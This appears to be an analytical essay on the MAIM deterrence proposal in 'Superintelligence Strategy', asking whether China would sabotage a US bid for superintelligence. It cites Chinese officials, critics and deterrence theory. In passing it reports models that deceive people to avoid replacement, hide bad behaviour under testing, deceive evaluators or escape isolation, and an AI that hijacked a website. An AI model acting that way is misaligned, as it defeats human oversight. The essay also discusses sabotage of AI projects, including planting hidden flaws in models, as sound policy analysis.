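# Would China sabotage an American bid for superintelligence? The assumptions behind "Superintelligence Strategy"

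## What the paper proposes and what it assumes about China

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on how the United States and other great powers should deal with AI far more capable than people. Hendrycks founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips and dangerous AI models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as states guard enriched uranium. Competitiveness covers domestic chip factories, drones, and laws for a heavily automated economy. These two parts are fairly ordinary policy applied to a new technology, but deterrence is more unusual. *Superintelligence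 Strategy* argues that if any country makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage it, and that the prospect of sabotage can keep countries from making the bid. In the paper's main example, the United States makes the bid and China is the rival.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all of them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about superintelligence and find AGI an unhelpful concept, because AI abilities are so uneven. The models of 2024 could solve hard physics problems and still miscount the letter r in "strawberry", so nobody could name the day AGI arrived. The three think the most likely route to superintelligence is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, with each generation designing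 the next. AI that only helps human researchers does not count, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to the paper's critics.

The deterrence part is modeled on the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction, or MAD. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough well-protected warheads to destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither could gain by striking first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each great power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They use "maim" to mean disabling a project by anything from covert tampering to a missile. The parallel is loose, since under MAD a state threatens revenge for an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to stop a project before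 anyone finishes it.

### Why a rival would sabotage

The argument rests mainly on two possible outcomes, which the Center summarizes in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*. If the United States builds superintelligence, it will either keep or lose control of the system.

If the United States keeps control of a superintelligence, China faces a country with superhuman scientists and engineers working around the clock on weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think any particular weapon matters less than the pace, because the leader would develop and field new breakthroughs faster than anyone could respond, and might eventually find a way around nuclear deterrence. The paper calls this a strategic monopoly, meaning dominance so complete that even nuclear-armed rivals cannot resist. Washington could promise to use its power gently, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once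 it had that power.

If the United States loses control of the system, no state or company can direct or stop it, and everyone is in danger, including China.

So China has a reason to disable the project whether or not American engineers succeed in controlling what they build. This reasoning holds only if China believes that superintelligence is possible, that the American project might reach it, and that the result would be as powerful as the authors think.

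Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the paper, object that the United States and China are only months apart in AI, which makes a monopoly seem unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months' lead would matter more in a recursion, because the first country to automate its research could multiply its research effort and leave the other far behind. The recursion is therefore the paper's main candidate for a red line, an act that a state says, or lets others infer, it will answer with force or sabotage.

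Frontier AI development depends on enormous, conspicuous facilities and on companies whose security is weak by the standards of a capable intelligence service. The authors estimate that hardening all of this would take years and hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could interfere in the meantime. "Superintelligence Strategy" ranks the possible interference on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on facilities, and broader hostilities that include threats to things unconnected with AI. The authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They also want both sides to know the steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

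In the last step of the argument, a government that can foresee all this expects to lose its project before completion, and so has no reason to start one. If the theory is right, sabotage will therefore rarely be necessary.

### The Manhattan Project example

The paper argues against a real proposal. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe this as a project to build superintelligence and gain a strategic monopoly. But the commission urged "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability", as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* records. The authors have replaced AGI with a more alarming goal.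 They may be right that one leads to the other, but a Chinese official reading the recommendation would have seen "AGI", a term the paper itself dismisses as too vague to be useful.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a scenario in which the government uses emergency powers to channel AI chips into a compound in the American desert, where satellites can see it. The compound is staffed with top researchers, a large share of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. The paper then sets out the different ways the project could end.

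At the first fork, China either maims the project or does not. If it does, the two countries escalate. If it does not, the outcome depends on which country pulls ahead and whether that country keeps control of its recursion. If the United States leads and keeps control, it may obtain a superweapon and crush China. It may also fail to obtain one, in which case the balance of power barely shifts, but China condemns the American bid for a monopoly as a severe escalation. If China leads, keeps control and builds the superweapon, it crushes the United States. If either country leads and loses control, everyone dies, an outcome "Superintelligence Strategy" calls omnicide.

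"Superintelligence Strategy" calls extreme escalation the typical result and omnicide the worst foreseeable one. Only one ending gives the project's backers what they wanted. The paper includes branches on which China wins the race because an American lead isn't guaranteed. Hendrycks said of the two countries in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security: "We can't assume that one will have a substantial lead over the other."

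The decision tree works fairly well as a warning to Americans, but it is a thin picture of China. The branches carry no probabilities, and at the first fork China decides only whether to sabotage the American project. China might instead doubt that the project will succeed, plan to copy the results and follow closely behind, or offer to negotiate. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes clear which branch it expects in the text beside the tree, which says that "China would not sit idle waiting to accept the US's dictates". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the tree too pessimistic because it presupposes that China sees superintelligence as a threat to its existence and takes that threat seriously enough, before anyone has built it, to risk war. Mowshowitz thinks that is "very far from obvious".

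### Three premises about China and the United States

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, has put the argument in a form that is easier to test. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks it into three claims, each depending on the one before:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar.
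2. Expecting that, China will maim.
3. Faced with maiming, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

Disempowerment here means that either the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang never quite say that China expects this. They write that a rival with vastly more powerful AI would be "a severe national security emergency" and, in the same sentence, that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". That sentence goes straight from the situation to how governments will respond, but a government would first have to notice the situation and agree that it is an emergency.

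Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis questioned whether states have that much foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that many American national security analysts already understand the stakes, and that one should assume Chinese analysts are "just as alert to the strategic importance of AI". That is a sensible first guess about a competent adversary, but it infers Chinese thinking entirely from evidence about American thinking.

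"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts without qualification that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". Delaney sets a modest bar for counting this prediction as correct, which is that the action delays American AI development by at least six months. The paper says a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The prediction therefore depends on what Beijing believes about a project, even if Beijing is wrong. It would leave a dangerous project alone if it thought the project was harmless, and might sabotage a harmless one out of the opposite mistake.

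"Superintelligence Strategy" offers the least support for the claim that Washington would back down. It argues that states seeking a monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion", and that the result "may be a stalemate". A prudent and well-informed government would reason this way, but the paper's most fully worked example, the Manhattan Project tree, begins after a government has gone ahead anyway and deterrence has already failed. Delaney puts the chance that the whole chain holds at about one in four.

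All three claims depend on how governments see each other, as "Superintelligence Strategy" acknowledges. It presents as an advantage that MAIM can do without lengthy treaty negotiations, since "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". But this is a demanding condition. According to Mowshowitz, every major player would have to take superintelligence seriously, know that at least one other player does too, and be confident that a rival would intervene and that the intervention would either succeed or end in total war. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. The paper also uses the term, saying that each side's readiness to maim "must be common knowledge". According to a caption comparing the two standoffs, MAIM can describe the current situation "once" that condition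 holds.

None of the 52 references in "Superintelligence Strategy" is a Chinese government document or a Chinese strategist's work on how Beijing sees superintelligence, though one would expect some evidence of how far China has recognised the situation. The references that touch on China are by outsiders: Graham Allison's book on whether America and China can avoid war, the commission's report, a Reuters story about a Chinese semiconductor fund, a think-tank study of drones in a war over Taiwan, and a history of how American officials debated attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The nearest thing to a Chinese source is a video from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which the paper cites for the opinions of Rich Sutton, a Western computer scientist who thinks humanity should not resist being succeeded by AI.

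This gap matters less for one version of the argument. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a closely related paper, Katzke and Futerman state that the case for an American race assumes both that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are "rational actors aware of ASI's strategic implications". They argue that if both assumptions hold, the race becomes extremely dangerous, because China can follow the same reasoning. Someone who wants a Manhattan Project because superintelligence will decide everything can hardly count on China not to notice. This is a strong reply to American hawks and needs no Chinese sources, but it doesn't show that China shares the hawks' view. It also isn't independent support for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who thank Katzke for contributing to their draft.

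### A forecast or a recommendation

Delaney draws two conclusions from the premises. Descriptive MAIM is the forecast that Chinese threats or sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that policy should encourage such a standoff, since the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly and carefully while each can still stop the other. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes a crude MAIM that arises by default from a better one that governments would have to build deliberately.

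Delaney notes "some confusion" between the two in the responses to the paper, and adds that the original defended both. The confusion is understandable, because the paper and the articles promoting it differ on whether MAIM already exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default regime in a heading and refers a few paragraphs later to "today's default condition of MAIM", but its appendix describes a dynamic that "may soon exist between major powers". Hendrycks, announcing the paper in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, wrote that the world was already approaching such a dynamic. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the authors' op-ed in Time, said that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations wake up to the possibility. The difference matters because only a deterrent that already exists could be restraining anybody now.

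"Superintelligence Strategy" moves between describing a standoff over AI and recommending policy. Its list of questions and answers denies that it advocates attacking other countries' AI facilities, and compares its approach to that of the analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. Yet much of the paper is advice. It recommends that states improve their ability to sabotage AI projects by cyberattack, leave datacenters unfortified, build them far from cities, and open them to inspection. It wants the standoff to give way eventually to a slow recursion, in which AI develops better AI under international supervision. Varun Krovi, who heads the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the paper "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action".

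By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja had changed what they meant by MAIM. They now call the default "unstructured preemption", in which states lash out at each other's projects on poor information, and use MAIM for the more stable arrangement that governments could make out of it. This usage is clearer and easier to defend, but it doesn't change the forecast about China, because even unstructured preemption requires China to see the threat and be willing to act on it.

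The recommendation can still hold if China does not yet see an American project the way "Superintelligence Strategy" assumes. Delaney lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, and one is to make China more aware of, and more concerned about, the risks of racing to superintelligence. There would be little need for that policy if Beijing already saw an American project that way.

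## What Chinese officials and experts say about the risk

The first premise in Delaney's version of the argument is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that Beijing would recognize the danger in time. A government would need to be very confident that a rival was about to dominate it before it risked a war, but training AI models is a normal, legitimate business today, and a country whose models are only a little behind has less reason to panic. They think the United States could conceivably gain a decisive advantage simply because China failed to understand what was happening. Delaney has also said elsewhere that influential people in China are more inclined than Americans to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will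 lead to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered this objection, and a similar one from David Abecassis, in September 2025. They first argue that intelligence services routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, so preparations could begin even if nobody in Beijing believed in superintelligence. That seems right, but ordering an attack is not routine, and China's leaders would want a reason to do it. Their second argument is that Chinese analysts are probably "just as alert" as American ones, but they cite no Chinese official, analyst or document to support this. They also concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though they expect this to change, as attitudes to nuclear deterrence did.

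Chinese officials and scientists have since published a good deal on the subject. Their writing shows three fears: that America will dominate, that AI will escape human control, and that AI will cause disorder inside China. The first premise of "Superintelligence Strategy" is about American dominance, and loss of control also matters to the paper's wider argument. The fear of disorder inside China gives that argument very little support.

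### Loss of control

On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI may develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

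The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. The same paragraph covers deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and the next is about a few rich countries holding 87% of large models. Qing quotes Xi Jinping several times, but the sentence about human survival is in Qing's own voice. jacquesthibs notes that some readers take it as the journal's view, not a change of policy. The translation is also disputed, since some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst". The usual technical term is arguably 智能爆炸, which *从 AGI 到 ASI* ("From AGI to ASI"), a 2026 discussion note from ShanghaiTech University, pairs with the English "Intelligence Explosion". But the choice of word matters less than the rest of the sentence, which describes AI acquiring goals of its own and endangering everyone.

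The sentence seems deliberate. Eleven days later, Qiushi's website (求是网) reprinted it word for word in a shorter version of the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

Qing's remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. They include better tools for detecting risks, help for poorer countries, red lines, and assurance that AI always stays under human control. Qing wants cooperation to begin with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and wants industry to keep reasonable room to experiment. Qing doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Qing does complain about an unnamed country or countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, but never suggests that one of them might build a superintelligence and use it to subdue China. Someone who knew only this essay would expect Beijing to ask for a say in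 international decisions about AI.

An earlier interview goes further on slowing down. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; 彭 and 曾, 2026) appeared in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, on January 9, 2026. Peng Fei, a commentator at the paper, spoke with Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. Zeng calls alignment failure and loss of control the core risk of superintelligence, because its abilities could magnify a slight difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. He says the usual method of training models on human feedback will probably not work on such a system. He also mentions findings that current language models sometimes deceive people to avoid being replaced, and hide bad behavior when they notice they are being tested.

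In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an English version for foreign readers, Zeng concludes that "it is better to slow down a bit" and make safety solid. The English excerpts leave out the findings about deception, the sentence naming loss of control as the core risk, and Peng's remark that some developed countries are flooring the accelerator on superintelligence. The newspaper includes a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily its own.

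Zeng describes AGI as a tool with broad prospects but expects superintelligence to be almost a living thing. The American commission asked for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, so an official who shared Zeng's view might see that project as an attempt to build a very good tool. Zeng does warn against an arms race, but the remedy Zeng proposes is an international body with real powers and restraint by the countries that are ahead.

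Chinese regulation also addresses the risk of losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at Anthropic, the American AI company, warned about in September. Zheng Youde (郑, 2026), writing for the business outlet Yicai in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* ("Preventing AI 'loss of control': how China and the US can cooperate"), says China's newest AI safety framework covers models that acquire resources without permission, deceive their evaluators or break out of isolation. Zheng takes these dangers seriously but thinks a few incidents in tests can't justify a general pause.

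Not everyone in the party press thinks there is much to fear. In a June 2026 article in Red Flag Manuscripts (红旗文稿), *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), Yang Jianlei wrote that AI is a tool without consciousness or values of its own. Yang attributes the panic about machines replacing people to technical ignorance and thinks it could lead to strategic misjudgment. *Qiushi*'s website carried this article five months before it carried Qing's. The party press seems to tolerate both views, so a single quotation from it is not enough to show what Beijing believes.

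### American power and disorder at home

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has more to do with any decision about sabotage than a theory journal does, because his ministry handles espionage and counterintelligence. His essay on AI risks appeared in a cyberspace policy magazine in September 2026, and JRJ's (金融界) *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks") summarizes it.

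Chen begins with political security. More than 500 million people in China use AI products, Chen says, and hostile forces can now produce political rumors, fake videos and automated comments cheaply and in bulk. The second risk is cyberattacks. Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI is used for both attack and defense, and sees a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure. Chen also lists leaks of secrets, technological monopoly by certain countries, strain on social governance, and a transformation of warfare, but does not give loss of control its own heading.

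Several of these involve American power, so Chen's concerns go beyond censorship. But the advantages Chen describes are familiar. An enemy with better AI finds more software flaws, restricts exports more effectively, or takes the initiative on a battlefield. These are good reasons to worry about the United States, but they are far from a prediction that China will stop being a great power. Chen proposes modernizing the national security system and improving AI governance, judging by the introduction in Caixin's (财新网) *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) ("State security minister Chen Yixin writes on AI governance").

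The ministry pays some attention to AI that misbehaves on its own. Four days after news of the essay, it released details of AI "hijacking" a website and secretly setting up an "underground forum", according to China News Service's (中新网) *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026). Chen's list has no heading for loss of control, but that is weak evidence that the ministry ignores the subject. It probably means that loss of control was not the first thing Chen wanted readers to think about.

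Li Yan comes closest to expressing the fear that the first premise requires. Li directs the president's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked think tank in Beijing. Li wrote *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) in response to Anthropic's announcement that it had built Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and would share it only with selected partners. Li thinks such models can penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and defense, and that they give the leading countries "a near-monopolistic form of digital sovereignty". Li writes that China's national security will be in grave danger if the country faces a full blockade in models, computing power and standards.

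Li fears American dominance through AI, and Li's job is to think about foreign powers, so this gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support. But Li is mainly afraid that America will shut China out. Access to last year's models would hardly help China against the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine. Li's remedies suit the smaller problem of exclusion. Li says China should develop technology it controls, build a better system of governance than the West's, and promote multilateral cooperation. Li doesn't discuss superintelligence, or any act that China would answer with force.

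### AGI taken seriously, superintelligence less so

Several outside experts on Chinese AI used to insist that China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming and worth enormous investment. The journalist Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* and found that certainty weakening. A leaked transcript from May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe, though he admits to being an outlier.

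The companies are now quite open about self-improvement. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". This is awkward for *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion. If China's own companies treat recursive self-improvement as a sensible engineering goal, Beijing will find it harder to call it an act of war when Americans pursue it, though it could still object to an American lead.

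Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AGI but give much less thought to superintelligence. This is one observer's impression, and it concerns companies. But if officials share the attitude, that would undermine the first premise, which depends on China expecting superintelligence to make its owner too powerful to resist. AGI alone would be a large economic and military asset, but both countries might well have it within months of each other.

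Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, says American researchers tend to imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software, while Chinese researchers more often expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Qian suspects that each side's picture reflects what it already has, since America is rich in chips and China is strong in manufacturing, and concludes that neither country is well placed to recognize what the other is building. If so, Chinese analysts could be as clever and alert as American ones and still miss an intelligence recursion because they were watching for something else. This is a better objection about foresight than the claim that Beijing isn't paying attention. The ShanghaiTech note also predicts that superintelligence will come through a series of breakthroughs instead of a single explosion, but it draws on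 research from Google's DeepMind, so it is poor evidence of a distinctively Chinese view.

Sheehan thinks the difference extends to the political leadership. Americans fit every new result into a story about AGI, Sheehan told Thompson, while China's leaders look at the evidence "without the conclusion in mind". They care about AI more than any other technology, but they see it as a way to improve manufacturing, science and many other industries. Sheehan also doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage, and reports that nuclear security specialists have trouble with the idea. This doubt also weakens the premise, because Chinese strategists may have considered American dominance through superintelligence and found it implausible, rather than failed to foresee it.

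Delaney's remark about language models therefore seems about half right. It fits the researchers who put their hopes in robots, and Yang, who wants China to break with what Yang sees as the West's habit of piling up computing power. But it fits the heads of the leading Chinese laboratories less and less well.

### What each fear would lead to

The table shows roughly what a government would want to do if it had only one of the three fears.

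| Fear | Sabotage abroad | Catching up | Regulation at home | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American dominance | Possible, if catching up looks hopeless | Likely | Little reason | Possible, to limit both sides |
| Loss of control | Possible, if an American disaster looks close | Risky, since it adds another dangerous project | Likely | Likely |
| Disorder at home | Very unlikely | Little bearing | Likely | Limited, mostly about misuse |

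Fear of American dominance is the strongest reason for sabotage, but it is also a reason to catch up, and as long as catching up seems feasible, it would do China less harm than a war. Li recommends it as state policy. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu is plainly alarmed about American power and is working to build a competitor. In a September 2026 post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu wrote that Anthropic must not control the most advanced AI and that companies should supply it to everyone cheaply and openly.

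People who fear loss of control have reason to restrain their own laboratories first, because a Chinese system that escapes control is as dangerous to China as an American one. They would also like to restrain the Americans, and sabotage is a conceivable way to do it. But Zeng and Qing both favor working through international institutions, and Zheng favors talks between Washington and Beijing.

The fear of disorder at home is the easiest to misread. China censors chatbots, registers models and hunts for deepfakes, so it clearly wants control over AI. That doesn't mean it would attack a datacenter in Texas, since an attack would do nothing about rumors on the Chinese internet. Much of what Americans know about Chinese AI policy concerns this kind of domestic control, so it offers very little evidence for or against the first premise.

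Real governments have all of these fears at once, in proportions that outsiders can't measure. Published texts also may not show what officials privately think, so public silence about sabotage is weak evidence that nobody in Beijing has considered it. The Ministry of State Security wouldn't announce a sabotage plan in a magazine, and an analyst at CICIR could write one thing for foreign readers and another for the Politburo. *Qiushi*'s writers address party members and, increasingly, poorer countries that China hopes to lead on AI governance, so they have reasons to talk about cooperation whatever they privately expect.

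It is stronger evidence about whether the readiness to sabotage is common knowledge, as *Superintelligence Strategy* requires. A secret Chinese assessment cannot create that common knowledge. If China's leaders privately believe the first premise, they have not told Washington so in any of these texts, though they may have done so through private channels.

### Whether to raise Beijing's concern on purpose

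In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics blogger Smith (2026) puts Delaney's proposal to raise China's concern more bluntly: "we need to make CHINA properly scared." Smith wrote this in September, the week after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic made AI extinction national news and the company's chief executive called for slower progress.

This argument has some merit. If Beijing underrates the danger of losing control of AI, it will regulate its laboratories too lightly and have little interest in an agreement. If China came to fear that danger, American politicians who refuse to slow down because China won't would also lose their best excuse.

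Nobody can control which fear a warning produces. Anthropic described Mythos as too dangerous to release widely, an unusually frightening statement from a company. Li concluded that China needed its own technology, and Chen treated the model as a cyberattack risk. Neither took it as a warning that humans might lose control of AI. A campaign to alarm Beijing could easily have the same result on a larger scale and speed up the race it was meant to slow.

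Americans who warn about the risk also have a credibility problem. Zheng finds it very odd that the companies issuing the warnings keep building the models, and suspects that talking about safety may help them compete. The US government restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so a warning from it would raise at least as much suspicion.

If the campaign did persuade China's leaders that an American superintelligence would destroy them, they might act too early. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge a warning from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, that a state could attack a rival's project prematurely because of poor intelligence. They reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger. That is true, but deliberately frightening a nuclear power that lacks a clear picture of what American laboratories are doing would make it worse. Warnings about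 loss of control carry less of this risk, especially when they come from Chinese scientists such as Zeng, who can publish them in the *People's Daily* without anyone suspecting an American trick.

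## Arguments from deterrence theory about whether China would act

Even if China's leaders concluded that an American superintelligence would leave them powerless, Delaney's version of the argument would still require China to attack the project and the United States to give it up rather than fight. Most published criticism of MAIM concerns these two steps.

To deter a government is to attach a cost to something it wants to do, so that it decides not to. David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed. With China as the country making the threat, they are roughly these:

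1. The United States can't build superintelligence without crossing China's red line.
2. China can tell when the United States crosses it.
3. China can communicate the line clearly.
4. China is believably able to carry out its threat.
5. China is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the United States expects to gain.
7. The American government responds to costs and benefits.

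Abecassis thinks MAIM has trouble with most of these, and that the red lines are its biggest weakness.

### Unclear red lines and small steps

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the trigger for retaliation under MAD, a nuclear launch, is unmistakable, visible in time to react, and easy to trace to the country responsible. A Chinese leader deciding whether to sabotage an American project would have no comparable event to react to. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, a tactic known as salami slicing, and never give China an obvious moment to intervene.

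*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis objects that AI abilities advance broadly, so a model that gets better at programming probably gets better at AI research too, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be, and models often improve after training as people give them better tools. Abecassis also thinks this red line comes very late, because once AI research is fully automated, progress might be so fast that China would have no time to respond.

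Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

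These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but in both, everyone can recognize the forbidden act once it happens. If AI's share of a laboratory's research rises from 70% in spring to 80% in autumn, China's leaders will have no such event to respond to, and in any particular month waiting will look safer than attacking.

The objection is therefore strong for missile strikes but much weaker for minor sabotage. China would lose little by spoiling a training run, even if the attack proved premature, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, limited attacks to show Washington what China will not tolerate.

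Abecassis would set the line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. That would solve much of the problem, but it would also prevent advanced AI altogether. China would presumably have to accept the same limit on its own companies, which badly want those chips.

### What China could observe

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and datacenters, the easiest things to watch, are poor guides to progress because progress also comes from better algorithms, which can't be seen from outside. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with much less hardware than American rivals used, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

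Arnold worries that a government might mistake a large but ordinary cloud computing project for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it, or might miss a real bid. Fear of missing a real bid makes mistaken sabotage more likely, and each side knows that the other is under the same pressure. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a warning from an earlier essay with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

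*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections, which states could demand under threat of sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because China would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat but would need a working threat to get the inspections. China could avoid this problem by threatening things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but that would look like blackmail and give Washington strong reason to resist.

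Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the concern about poor intelligence by saying that any race carries the same danger. This is a fair defense of their policy advice, but it does very little to support the forecast, because if China can't tell what is happening, it may attack the wrong project or none at all.

But the observation problem is probably less serious for China than for the United States. Arnold's main example is of Americans failing to notice something in China. AI Frontiers calls security at Western laboratories "shockingly lax" and says China may have the easier task, though it would have to watch at least a dozen American developers. To detect a recursion, China would need to know how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems were doing. It could learn that from someone inside the company, but not from satellites.

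### China's fear of retaliation

Another objection is that the United States could deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that retaliation and attribution would be as reliable with AI as they are under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM requires neither, because it relies on pre-emption instead of revenge. They argue that the prospect of losing the project could deter Washington even if no one could prove who had sabotaged it, and they compare this approach with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

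This argument covers whether China could retaliate but not whether the United States would, which is what Beijing would worry about. Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to an attack, while the United States has thousands. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example also works against them. If vague American nuclear threats have kept rivals from attacking the power grid, they might also keep China from attacking datacenters.

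Secrecy would help China somewhat, since Washington can't easily punish an attack it can't trace. Delaney suggests that China could covertly hire American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage a datacenter's grid connection. But escalating attacks are meant to show the United States that China objects and will go further, which works only if Washington knows, or at least strongly suspects, that China is responsible.

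China's position is worse higher up the escalation ladder. Delaney notes that its long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, don't seem to allow a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. An American commander would see missiles coming and have minutes to guess what they carried. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attack as a step between cyberattack and general war, but that step may hardly exist for China if it attacks the American mainland by missile. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

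That leaves China mainly with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which may not be enough. According to MIRI, a developer whose training run has gone wrong can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips sit in many buildings under different operators, who could switch off the power before an attack spread far.

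Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage, largely because the supply chain for advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Delaney also suggests that China could take the easier step of planting hidden flaws in American models, or merely claiming to have done so, which might make the Pentagon hesitate to use them for anything important.

On balance, fear of retaliation makes China unlikely to attack openly on American soil unless the two countries are already fighting over Taiwan. It is a weaker deterrent to covert sabotage, which is also less likely to cause a long delay.

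### Catching up or stealing the models

China could also wait and copy American models. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, and a trained model is a set of files that a capable intelligence service could probably steal. If China expects to stay close, it need not fear an American monopoly and has no reason to risk a war to prevent one.

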